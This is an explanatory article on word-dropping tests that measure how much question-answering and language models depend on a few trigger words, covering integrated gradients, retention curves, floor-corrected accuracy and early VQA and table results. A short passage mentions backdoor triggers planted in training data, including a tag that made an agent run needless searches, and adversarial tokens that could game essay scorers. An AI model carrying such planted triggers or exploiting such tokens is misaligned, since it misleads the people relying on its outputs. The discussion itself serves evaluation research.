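# Word-dropping tests for measuring how much a trained model depends on a few trigger words

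## Trigger words and the problem of answers that do not change

A word-dropping test measures how much a trained model's accuracy depends on a small number of words. The tester chooses a set of words, deletes all words outside the set from every test input, runs the unchanged model on what remains and counts the right answers. Repeating this with larger sets gives a curve of accuracy against the number of words kept. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test for question-answering networks and called it an overstability test. Researchers have since run related deletion tests on large language models.

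The 2018 paper opens with an example from visual question answering, in which a model answers ordinary English questions about images. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested a 2017 network that answered 61.1% of such questions correctly, compared with 66.7% for the best system at the time. They showed it a photograph of a building and asked, "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The network correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking. In their conference slides, they show that it also answered "very" when they used "asymmetrical", which reverses the meaning of the original question.

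The first answer is fine on its own, but the question's key word seems to have had almost no effect on it. The network relied on a few other words, such as "how" and "bricks".

### Why test accuracy misses this

Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples that the model did not see in training. They usually collect one large pool of examples and split it at random. In the notation of *MUTANT* (2020), a training method for visual question answering, this gives

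$$P_{train}(A \mid Q, I) = P_{test}(A \mid Q, I)$$

where A is the answer, Q the question and I the image. Whatever habits the training answers have, the test answers have too. If nearly every training question about how symmetrical something is has the answer "very", nearly every such test question will have it as well, and a network that never learned the word "symmetrical" loses almost nothing. The remedy that Mudrakarta and colleagues propose in their slides follows from this: add questions that contain "symmetrical" and have some other answer.

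In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy version of the problem by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other corners, the network dropped to random guessing because it had learned position.

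Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) measured this effect for real questions about real images in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. Models of the time overwhelmingly answered "how many" questions with "2" and "what color" questions with "white". A rule that looks only at the first few words of the question, and gives the most common training answer for questions of that type, scores 35.13% on the first version of the standard VQA dataset. When Agrawal and colleagues redistributed the examples so that no pairing of question type and answer occurred in both training and test data, the rule's score fell to 8.39% (it would have been zero if the people who supplied the answers had always agreed). The best full model they tested, which also used the images, fell from 60.97% to 34.39% when trained and tested on the new split, even though the images were no harder. *C-VQA* (2017), another re-splitting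 of the same dataset, offers the explanation that the biases of the data are easier to learn than the content of images.

### Trigger words and shortcuts

A *trigger word* is a word whose presence largely fixes a model's answer, or at least the type of answer. For example, models answer questions containing "how many" with a number, and the models that Agrawal and colleagues describe very often answer "2". Models learn trigger words from ordinary data, whereas a backdoor trigger is a string that an attacker plants in the training data to set off a chosen behavior. Experimenters sometimes plant strings too. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a tag inserted into factual training questions later led an agent to run needless searches on mathematics problems with the same tag.

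A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset but is not what the task's designers wanted to test. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that rely on grass to recognize cows, and so do well when the cow is on grass but fail when it stands on a beach.

The word "many" in a question indicates that the answer is a number, and any competent reader uses it that way. It becomes a shortcut only when the model goes straight from "many" to "2" without counting.

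### Overstability and oversensitivity

A model is *overstable* if its output stays the same when the meaning of the input changes, as with the spherical bricks, and *oversensitive* if its output changes when the meaning does not.

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested whether conversation systems change their replies when a message's meaning changes and keep them when it does not. A system should reply differently to "I want some coffee" and "I don't want some coffee", but the same way to "Ben ate the carrot" and "Ben ate carrot". One of their models, which replied to technical-support messages, failed both tests. Niu and Bansal scored its replies by how well their technical verbs matched those in the correct replies to the original messages. Negating the main verb of the message should have lowered the score, but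 it went from 5.94 to 6.06, a difference within the noise. Dropping common words such as "the" should not have changed the score, but it fell to 5.49. These scores are very low on a scale of 100, so the model was poor to begin with, and the contrast is suggestive at most.

Automatic essay scorers also have both faults, according to *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021). Adding as few as three tokens (words or pieces of words) could raise or lower the scores of about 99% of the essays. That paper calls the added tokens "triggers" too, but they come from a deliberate search for damaging strings. A student could in principle use them to cheat.

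*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) identified overstability to edits of the passage. In reading comprehension, a system must pick out the part of a paragraph that answers a question. Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They left each question unchanged and added one sentence to the end of the paragraph. To write that sentence, they replaced names, numbers and some other words in the question, invented a false answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. For example, one question asks what city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer in the paragraph is Prague. The added sentence is about someone named Tadakatsu, who moved to Chicago in 1881.

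The systems mostly failed to distinguish the added sentence, which is about somebody else, from the text that answers the question. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the given answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers from the added sentence. People had far less trouble, and their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with one randomly chosen distractor sentence per paragraph.

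This counts as overstability even though the systems changed their answers when they should have kept them. The systems treated the sentence about Tadakatsu like a sentence about Tesla that would have answered the question, despite the difference in meaning.

Jia and Liang also tried to fix the fault by retraining, and the result showed the same problem as the stars and moons example. They retrained one model on paragraphs that contained unpolished versions of such distractors, and its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and a few familiar false answers.

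### The same faults in language models

Language models still have this problem, though the evidence is more uneven than the most striking example suggests. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with much the same grammatical pattern. They attribute this to models learning to associate a sentence pattern with a subject area, here countries. A memorized link between Paris and France would produce the same answer, so the example alone does not show which explanation is right.

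The controlled experiment by Shaib and colleagues is better evidence. They trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on facts set in fixed sentence patterns, then changed the words while keeping the patterns. The models completed 91% to 93% of the facts correctly with synonyms and 90% to 93% with antonyms, even though antonyms should have destroyed the meaning. With random words they completed only 13% to 24%, so nonsense like the Paris string usually does not produce the expected answer. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what data those models were trained on. They did not test any models that reason before answering.

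Models also remain oversensitive to small edits. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making such edits to text, includes twelve cases from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, in which an edit that a user could make by accident turns a right answer wrong. A separate language model judged the two versions of each question equivalent in meaning. Because these twelve cases were selected, they don't show how often this happens. But average accuracy barely changes under such edits, so a stable test score does not rule out unstable individual answers.

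### Tables and pairs of sentences

Another task that matters for word-dropping tests is question answering over tables, in which a system gets a table and a question such as "which nation earned the most gold medals?" Mudrakarta and colleagues tested Neural Programmer, a network that turns the question into a short sequence of operations, much like a database query, and runs them on the table. They used WikiTableQuestions, which has 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. They use "trigger" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean a word that sets off one of these operations.

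In natural language inference, a model reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels for the relationship between them. If the premise is "The dog is asleep on the sofa", the hypothesis "An animal is asleep" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "No animal is asleep" conflicts with the premise, so the label is contradiction. "The dog is old" could be true or false given the premise, so the label is neutral.

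The word "no" in the second hypothesis is a problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) recount in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* that negation is such a strong sign of contradiction in the older datasets that a classifier can do well above chance from the hypothesis alone. Their own experiments show that current language models still keep part of their accuracy on such data after whole classes of words are removed.

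### How few words are enough

The word-dropping test measures overstability across a whole test set by finding how few distinct words a model needs to keep most of its accuracy. It deletes every word that is not on a short list, and the same list applies to every question. In an example from the slides of Mudrakarta and colleagues, "How many players scored more than 10 goals?" becomes "How many". If the model still answers a large share of the questions correctly, those answers depended little on the deleted words, at least on that test set.

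This differs from asking which words mattered for one particular answer. That is a job for *attribution*, which gives each input word a number for its contribution to the model's output. Attribution picked out "how" and "bricks" in the question about the building. It explains a single answer and leaves open whether the model gets by on the same few words in thousands of other questions. (The 2018 test does use attributions, but only to choose which words to keep.)

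The word-dropping test changes only the inputs to a trained model, whereas testing whether a dataset can be solved from part of its inputs requires training a new model on that part alone. Agrawal and colleagues report that a "blind" model, given the questions but never the images, scored 48.23% on the original VQA dataset. This score measures how well a model can do on the dataset using only the questions. A model trained on the full inputs might rely on the same cues or use much more information, and the blind model's score can't be used to tell which.

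In practice, it is harder to separate the model's effect on the score from the dataset's. A model can score well using only a few words if the test data make that possible, so a high score on stripped inputs always partly reflects the dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis go further and argue that, on the familiar inference benchmarks, a score that stays high after words are removed is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about the model.

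## Choosing the retained words and drawing the curve

The words that stay in every test input make up the *retained vocabulary*, and the plot of accuracy against its size is the *retention curve*. Mudrakarta and colleagues fill the retained vocabulary with words that often had the highest attribution in individual questions. Their procedure comes down to seven steps:

1. Run the model on each question and attribute its answer to the question's words.
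2. Record the word with the highest attribution in each question.
3. Rank all words by the number of questions in which they came top.
4. Keep the first *k* words of the ranking and delete all other words from every question.
5. Run the unchanged model on the stripped questions and compute its accuracy.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for values of *k* from zero to the full vocabulary.
7. Plot accuracy against *k*, with *k* on a logarithmic axis.

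The image network's full vocabulary was 5,305 words. On a logarithmic axis, the step from one word to two is as wide as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, so the effect of the first few words is easy to see. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so Mudrakarta and colleagues made theirs linear near zero to include the accuracy on empty questions.

Neural Programmer, the table network, complicates step 2. It selects four operations, each with a table column, and each selection has its own attributions, so one question can contribute several top words. Its vocabulary also includes a placeholder for unknown words and two markers that the preprocessing adds when part of a question matches the table. Mudrakarta and colleagues count these symbols as words. If the preprocessing runs before the deletion, a retained marker still indicates that a deleted word matched something in the table, so five retained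 items can hold slightly more information than five words.

### Integrated gradients

For step 1, Mudrakarta and colleagues use *integrated gradients*, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly, which makes it the obvious measure of how much a word matters.

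Gradients fail to show an input's importance when the output has leveled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients solve this by starting at an uninformative *baseline* input, moving in a straight line to the real input, and adding up the gradients along the way:

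$$IG_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here F is the probability of the model's answer, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and i is the index of one of the input's numbers. The variable α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

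That equals the total change in the output. The same holds with many inputs, where the attributions always sum to the change:

$$\sum_i IG_i(x, x') = F(x) - F(x')$$

Suppose a network gives the answer "very" a probability of 0.05 for an empty question and 0.85 for the full question. The attributions then sum to 0.80, however long the question is. Any words that made the answer less likely have negative attributions. To get one number per word, a tester can add up the attributions for all the numbers in the word's vector, as in *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021). Many models split words into pieces, and that paper then uses the highest piece's score as the score for the whole word.

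Mudrakarta and colleagues use an empty question as the baseline, made of the padding vectors that normally fill unused positions. They leave the image or table intact so that the attributions divide up only the change caused by the question's words. For Neural Programmer, they also set to zero a set of scores that link table columns to the question, since those scores depend on the question's words.

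They leave out of the attribution step every question that the image network answers the same way when the question's words are removed. If the answer's probability is 0.70 without the words and 0.72 with them, the attributions sum to only 0.02, and the top word may lead by a tiny margin. The rule is a bit crude, since it also drops a question whose answer stays the same while the answer's probability rises from 0.35 to 0.95. The excluded questions still count in step 5, since without them the accuracy on empty questions would be close to zero, and it is well above that.

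Programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions roughly add up to the change in output, and using more points if they don't. Mudrakarta and colleagues report in their slides a running time of less than half a second per input, so 10,000 questions would take under an hour and a half. Mudrakarta's *Adversarial Attacks on Question Answering models* provides notebooks for both networks. Captum, a software library of attribution methods, has a walk-through for an open visual question answering model.

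Integrated gradients need access to the inside of the model. A tester who can see only the outputs can use Anchor instead, which estimates how likely the prediction is to stay the same if one word remains and the others vary. Anchor can be slow. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) report in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that the released version took almost two days on 10,000 documents, and that optimizing the code cut this to a little over an hour.

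The choice of attribution method can change which word ranks highest. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which change from 0 and 0 in the baseline to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attribute the whole change in output to the input that ends at 1, because the output equals that input all along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method changes the inputs one at a time and averages each one's effect over every order, which gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

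They prove that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind that always gives equal attributions to inputs with identical roles and values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. So the axioms are a good reason to choose integrated gradients, but they don't guarantee that the ranking in step 3 is the best.

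### Relative accuracy and share above the floor

Raw accuracy is hard to compare between models, since one may score 80% on intact inputs and another 35%. Mudrakarta and colleagues therefore plot *relative accuracy*, the accuracy on stripped inputs divided by the accuracy on intact inputs. If A(k) is the accuracy with k words kept and A(full) is the accuracy on intact inputs, then

$$R(k) = \frac{A(k)}{A(\text{full})}$$

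Relative accuracy gives the retained words credit for answers that the model gets right without any words. The accuracy on empty inputs, A(0), is the *floor*. (When no one has measured it, chance accuracy has to serve.) The *share above the floor* subtracts it from both parts of the fraction:

$$S(k) = \frac{A(k) - A(0)}{A(\text{full}) - A(0)}$$

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort help-desk tickets into categories such as billing, accounts and hardware. The classifier labels 80% of intact tickets correctly, and 30% when every word is removed. Empty tickets are all identical, so it must give them the same label. If that label is billing, then 30% of the tickets are about billing. The tester then runs the classifier with 1, 2, 5 and 20 words kept in each ticket.

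| Words kept | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Share above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 46% | 57.5% | 32% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 70% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 20 | 76% | 95% | 92% |
| All | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The classifier's relative accuracy is 37.5% with no words and more than 50% with one. That one word supplies only 32% of what the full text adds, and it takes two words to supply more than half. The two columns get closer as more words are restored, so the choice of measure matters most at the left end of the curve, where the striking claims come from.

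Relative accuracy can also hide a difference between models. Suppose a second classifier scores 80% on intact tickets and 46% with one word, the same as the first, but only 10% on empty tickets. Both have a relative accuracy of 57.5%. The share above the floor is 32% for the first classifier and 51% for the second, because the single word raises the second classifier's accuracy much more.

The share above the floor is unreliable when the model barely beats the floor. If a model scores 52% on intact inputs and 50% on empty ones, one percentage point is half of the scale, and noise can produce almost any curve. The share can also be negative when a few stray words mislead a model that would have guessed better from an empty input. It makes sense to report the raw accuracy and the floor as well, since readers can compute both measures from them.

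Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) made a similar correction in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They studied the words that people highlight as the reason for a text's label, and measured how much of a model's confidence remains when it sees only those words. One of their datasets contains Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks, and people generally highlight nothing in a harmless comment. The model also labels empty input as harmless, so highlighting nothing looked like an excellent explanation, scoring 0.971 out of 1 for the comment "makes sense . have a good one".

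Their corrected score subtracts the model's confidence on empty input. When confidence is lowest on the empty input and highest on the full text, their formula simplifies to

$$\frac{p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{empty}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{empty}}}$$

where p is the probability of the label that the model predicted from the full text. This is the share above the floor with probabilities in place of accuracies. After the correction, the highlighting in harmless comments turned out to be barely more informative than an empty input.

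### What the ranking does to the curve

A retained word can help only in inputs that contain it. If a ticket contains none of the retained words, the classifier sees an empty ticket and gives its usual answer. This limits how far the curve can rise:

$$A(k) - A(0) \leq c(k)$$

where c(k) is the share of inputs that contain at least one retained word. In the help-desk example the first word raises accuracy by 16 points, so it must occur in at least 16% of the tickets. If the word is "password", many customers must be writing about passwords. A word that occurs in two tickets out of 10,000 can move the curve by at most 0.02 points, however much the classifier depends on it there.

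Most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so a curve that starts with common words will usually flatten even if the model uses every word in its input. In the example, the gain per added word falls from 16 points for the first word to 14 for the second, about 3.3 for each of the next three, and 0.4 for each of the next fifteen.

Step 3 adds to this by ranking words on a count. Mor and colleagues point out that attributions in general are noisy, so a very common word such as "the" will sometimes score highly by accident, and will rank highly if this happens often enough. Dividing by the number of occurrences overcorrects, because a word that occurs once and comes top once gets a perfect score. The word "charles" could get an inflated score this way. Sundararajan and colleagues' classifier of question types treated it as a sign of a yes-or-no question, in a question about the basketball player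 Charles Oakley.

Mor and colleagues propose a compromise, which scores a word w by

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{A^+(w)}{\sum A^+} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) \cdot \frac{A^-(w)}{\sum A^-}$$

Here A⁺ counts the occurrences in which the method marked a word as important, A⁻ counts the other occurrences, and the sums run over all words. The parameter α is the assumed probability that such a mark is right. A word that is mostly unimportant when it occurs gets a lower score. The formula was designed for Anchor, but it works just as well with top attributions.

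The next table shows all three rankings for three words from the help-desk example, again with invented numbers. The attribution step covers 1,000 tickets of ten words each, no word occurs twice in a ticket, and α is 0.5.

| Word | Tickets containing it | Times top | Times top per occurrence | Compromise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 700 | 35 | 5% | −0.4% |
| scanner | 20 | 18 | 90% | 3.6% |
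| a customer's name | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.2% |

Ranking by count puts "the" first, dividing by occurrences puts the customer's name first, and the compromise puts "scanner" first, which is the only one of the three words a technician would look for. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* addresses the same problem by averaging the attributions, dropping rare words, and keeping only words that the method selects consistently when the model is retrained on different splits of the data.

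For a word-dropping test, though, favoring common words is partly an advantage, because the tester wants a short list that works across many inputs and a rare word appears in few of them. The drawback is that the early part of the curve then reflects how common the words are as well as how much the model depends on them.

The ranking also ignores how words work together. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses tiny models with four yes-or-no inputs to show a related problem in evaluating attribution methods. One model outputs 0.7 if either of the first two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if either of the other two is. Another uses the same numbers but requires both inputs of each pair. With the single best input, the either-or model outputs 0.7 and the other outputs 0. With the best two, they output 1.0 and 0.7, and the model that requires both inputs reaches 1.0 only when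 all four are present.

A retention curve rises early when any one of several words is enough alone, and late when the model needs them in combination. If "password" and "reset" usually occur in the same tickets and either is enough for the classifier, keeping the second word adds little, even if it ranks high. If the classifier needs "not" and "charging" together, keeping only one may have no effect.

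Edin and colleagues also compare two models that add up weighted inputs. One spreads its weights fairly evenly (0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4), and the other puts 0.7 on a single input. Given only their highest-weighted input, they output 0.4 and 0.7. This difference is a problem for Edin and colleagues, who want to grade attribution methods, because any good method looks better on the second model. A word-dropping test is meant to measure this difference, but the quality of the attributions can distort the measurement.

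The retention curve is a lower bound on the accuracy that the best k words could achieve. A curve that rises early shows that a few words are enough for many of the test inputs. If it rises late, the model may need many words, or the ranking may have missed a better set. Distinguishing these explanations would require finding the best set of k words, which is rarely practical, since a vocabulary of 5,305 words contains about 35 quadrillion sets of five. Ranking the words on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on another helps prevent chance patterns in the test questions from inflating the result.

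### Deletion, masking and word order

Mudrakarta and colleagues delete words outright, which makes the questions shorter. The main alternatives hide a word but keep its place:

- A *mask token* is a special symbol that some models see during training in place of missing words.
- *Attention masking* sets to zero the attention weights through which the other words take in information from the hidden word.
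- A *zero vector* can replace the word's own vector.

If the retained vocabulary is "many" and "goals", deletion reduces the question "How many players scored more than 10 goals?" to "many goals", with "goals" in second place. Attention masking keeps "goals" in its original place as the eighth word. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) identifies this as the difference between the two methods. Mask tokens also show the model how many words are missing, and the length of a question can be a clue to the answer.

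Masking depends more on the model. GPT-2, an early language model, has neither a mask token nor a padding token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-sequence token as a filler. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) uses a learned vector instead of a zero vector, because using zero assumes that it carries no information to the network. Another option is to have a second language model fill the gap with many plausible words and combine the predictions, but the 2021 paper on out-of-distribution problems found this more than ten times slower than its other methods. It would also change what a word-dropping test measures, since the tested model would again see complete questions, with guessed words in them.

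No method of removing words is right for every purpose, and *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and mask tokens. For a retention curve, it seems better to plot each method separately. If the curves differ a lot, part of the result comes from how the model handles gaps, which is one reason to question whether stripped text is a fair input.

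The deletion procedure that Mudrakarta and colleagues describe in their slides keeps the remaining words in their original order, which can carry a good deal of information. With "paid", "before" and "cancelled" in the retained vocabulary, one help-desk ticket becomes "paid before cancelled" and another "cancelled before paid", and the two customers may need different answers. A classifier that only counts words would treat them the same. To measure how much the model gains from word order, a tester can shuffle the retained words in each input, draw a second curve, and look at the gap between the two. The curves start together because shuffling has no effect when only one word is retained.

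### Control curves

A retention curve is much easier to interpret next to a few others. The simplest control keeps k words drawn at random from the vocabulary and averages the results over several draws. Comparisons with random choices are common in work on attribution. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), for example, uses a test that assumes a method's importance scores are very likely more faithful to the model than random ones. Random words are a weak control in a word-dropping test because most of them are rare, so few inputs contain any, and the curve will probably stay near the floor until k is large. Drawing random words that are about as common as the ranked ones makes the comparison stricter and more useful.

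A second control keeps the k most frequent words in the test set. If its curve matches the retention curve, the attributions are no better than word counts for choosing words. In help-desk tickets, the most frequent words will be "the", "my" and "to", which help little with sorting, so the retention curve should quickly rise above the control's. Question answering is different because "what", "is" and "how" are both very frequent and informative about the type of answer.

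The usefulness of frequent words depends on the task. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) identifies who wrote a text from common grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Its method was most accurate when it used between 40 and 70 of the most frequent ones, and accuracy changed little within that range. The method uses only these words from the start, so the result shows how well they can identify a writer. A model trained on full texts might rely on very different evidence.

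We can also draw a curve by deleting the top k words and keeping the rest. Mor and colleagues do this to grade their rankings. They remove the same k words from every document, leave documents without those words unchanged, and measure the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. This curve shows whether the model can do without the top words, while the retention curve shows whether those words are enough. Suppose the help-desk classifier recognizes account problems from either "password" or "login", and most such tickets contain both. It would still get most of its right answers whether we kept only "password" or deleted only "password".

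The most informative control also takes the most work. The tester strips the training data down to the same k words, trains a new classifier on it, and tests that classifier on the stripped test inputs. This is a *partial-input baseline*, like the "blind" model that learned from questions without images, except that the new classifier gets any images or tables in full. Its accuracy estimates how much the k words reveal about the right answers to anyone who has learned to use them.

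Carton and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their study of highlighted words. The words have "incidental" fidelity if they are enough for a model trained on full texts, and "potential" fidelity if they are enough for a model that had the chance to adapt to them. The two can differ widely. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was the most accurate of their four types of model on full texts. But when they removed all other words, RoBERTa kept less of its confidence than much simpler models did in five of six datasets. A strong model trained on full texts can therefore score low on stripped inputs.

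In the help-desk example, the unchanged classifier scored 70% with five words. If a new classifier trained on those five words scores 71%, the unchanged one already uses nearly all the information in them. If the new one scores 79%, the five words almost determine the category, and the unchanged classifier either misses some of the information in them or handles fragments poorly. If the new one scores well below 70%, it probably had too little training data or is too simple to use word order, and the tester should fix that problem before drawing its curve.

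## The first curves, from image and table question answering

The image network behind the first retention curve comes from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017). It turns the question into a series of vectors, uses them to weight the parts of the image, and always picks one of the 3,000 most common answers in the training data, however odd the question is. It scored 64.6% on the official VQA 1.0 test questions and 61.1% on the validation questions that Mudrakarta and colleagues used for their curve.

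When every question is empty, the network keeps about 44.3% of its accuracy. When "color" is the only retained word, it keeps more than 50%, a result Mudrakarta and colleagues report in their introduction. The next five words in their ranking are "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Their slides give a slightly different list, with "doing", "or" and "where" among the first eight. Accuracy rises with almost no dips as the retained vocabulary grows to all 5,305 words.

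### What "color" adds

The result for "color" sounds stronger than it is, because the network keeps 44.3% of its accuracy with no words at all. In percentage points, accuracy goes from about 27.1% with empty questions to a little over 30.5% with "color", and the full questions bring it to 61.1%. The one word supplies about 3.5 of the 34 points that the questions add, so its share above the floor is about a tenth:

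$$\frac{50 - 44.3}{100 - 44.3} = \frac{5.7}{55.7} \approx 0.10$$

The true share may be slightly higher, since Mudrakarta and colleagues state only that the curve passes 50%.

All of this gain comes from questions that contain "color", so at least 3.5% of the questions must contain the word. If 10% do, accuracy on those questions rises by about 35 points.

This may not be a fault. The network still has the image, and for a photograph of a red bus, "color" is enough to suggest the answer "red". A person with only the photograph and that one word would probably say the same. Answering "What color is the driver's hat?" requires more than the word "color", but average accuracy does not show how many questions are like that.

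### Whether the floor comes from the image

Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude from the 44.3% that the network relies largely on the image. The floor alone doesn't support this. *VQA* (2015), the paper that introduced the dataset, includes a rule that ignores both the image and the question and always answers "yes". It scores 29.66%, slightly more than the network's 27.1% on empty questions. (The two figures come from different parts of the dataset, so the small gap between them means little.)

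The 2015 paper also tested models that use more of the input. The last column below uses the "yes" rule as the floor and the best full model as the ceiling.

| Input used | Accuracy | Share above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "yes") | 29.66% | 0% |
| Image only | 28.13% | −5% |
| Question type only | 37.54% | 28% |
| Question only | 50.39% | 74% |
| Question and image | 57.75% | 100% |

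A model trained to answer from the image alone did slightly worse than the "yes" rule. So a network could score about 27% on empty questions by giving nearly all of them the same popular answer. It could also reach that score by using each image to guess the question people usually ask about such a scene. Counting how often the answer to an empty question changes with the image would distinguish these explanations, but Mudrakarta and colleagues report only the accuracy.

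The table also shows how much of this dataset a model can solve without images. People who saw only the questions got 40.81% right, about ten points less than the question-only model, probably because they didn't know which answers were most common in the dataset.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, had already compared the two inputs more directly in two earlier networks. They gave each network a question with an averaged image, an image with an averaged question, and both real inputs. Adding the question changed about 40% more answers than adding the image did, and they concluded that the answers depend mostly on the question. Kazemi and Elqursh's network could differ in this respect, but its floor alone would not show that.

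Mudrakarta and colleagues' other suggestion has better support. They suspect that the network uses words such as "many" and "there" to determine the answer type, then chooses among the few answers of that type that suit the image. All six of their top words help identify the question type. The question-type rule in the table, which gives the most common answer for each type without using the image, closes 28% of the gap between always answering "yes" and using the full model.

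### Half of each question

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh also came close to drawing a retention curve two years before the first one. They cut off each question after a given share of its words and plotted accuracy against that share, so the words they kept depended on position and differed between questions. With the first half of each question, three networks reached 67% to 74% of their full accuracy, and for 40% to 49% of the questions they gave the same answer as they did to the whole question. When asked "How many different directions are the benches facing?", the simplest network answered "yes" after "How", then "2" after "How many" and after every further word.

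Agrawal and colleagues call this jumping to conclusions. Subtracting the floor makes it look less hasty. The simplest network scored 54.13% with full questions, about 37% with half of each question, and 24% with the image alone. Half of the question therefore supplied a little over 40% of what the whole question adds. On average, the later words contributed at least as much to accuracy as the earlier ones. (The 24% is also 44% of the network's full accuracy, almost the same floor as in the 2018 test.)

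Mudrakarta and colleagues argue that their test explains these results and reveals more. Several of their top words usually come at the start of a question, which would explain why half a question is often enough. But "color" often comes in the middle, so a test that only cuts words off the end can miss it.

The 2016 study also removed one part of speech at a time. Across all questions, removing question words such as "what" changed the most answers, and removing pronouns changed the fewest. The pattern differed by question type. Adjectives mattered most for yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the cup empty?", and nouns mattered most when the answer was something other than yes, no or a number. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that nouns often received very little attribution in their network. Their ranking pools all question types, so it can understate the importance of words that matter a lot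 for only one type.

### Neural Programmer and its five words

Neural Programmer chooses one of 15 operations at each of its four steps. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (2016), which describes the version under test, gives the example "what was claudia roll's time?" The network first runs "reset" twice, which changes nothing here. It then uses "select" to find the matching cell in the "swimmer" column and "print" to return the entry in the "time" column.

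Mudrakarta and colleagues trained their own copy, which scored 33.5%. It kept more than half of that accuracy when they dropped all but five vocabulary items from the questions: "many", "number", "after", "total" and "tm_token". "tm_token" is one of the markers that the preprocessing adds when part of the question matches the table.

These five items come with a lot of extra information. Mudrakarta and colleagues kept the column-selection priors, which are scores based on matches between the question and the table's columns. In the 2016 paper, removing a similar feature lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 31.1%. The list also includes "tm_token", which suggests that the matching ran on the full questions before words were deleted, since words like "many" and "after" would rarely match a table by themselves.

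In the question about Claudia Roll, the network would still have the marker and a sign that something in the "swimmer" column matched. It would probably also have the match itself, which "select" needs to find her row. It would mainly lack the fact that the question asks for her time. This applies to many questions, because "select" appears in 66.7% of the programs that gave correct answers.

Some of the five items are also sensible cues for choosing an operation. The correct program for "what is the total number of teams?" counts the rows, and anyone writing a database query would interpret "total number" the same way. Programs that end by counting produce 30.7% of the network's correct answers. "After" is a sensible cue for the "next" operation, as in "who was the next appointed director after lee p. brown?"

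Other cues are bad. In Mudrakarta and colleagues' lists of trigger words for each operation, "many" also triggers "prev", which moves to the previous row, and "not" triggers "next". A retention curve doesn't separate the sensible cues from the bad ones, so the 50% doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on each.

### Programs for empty questions

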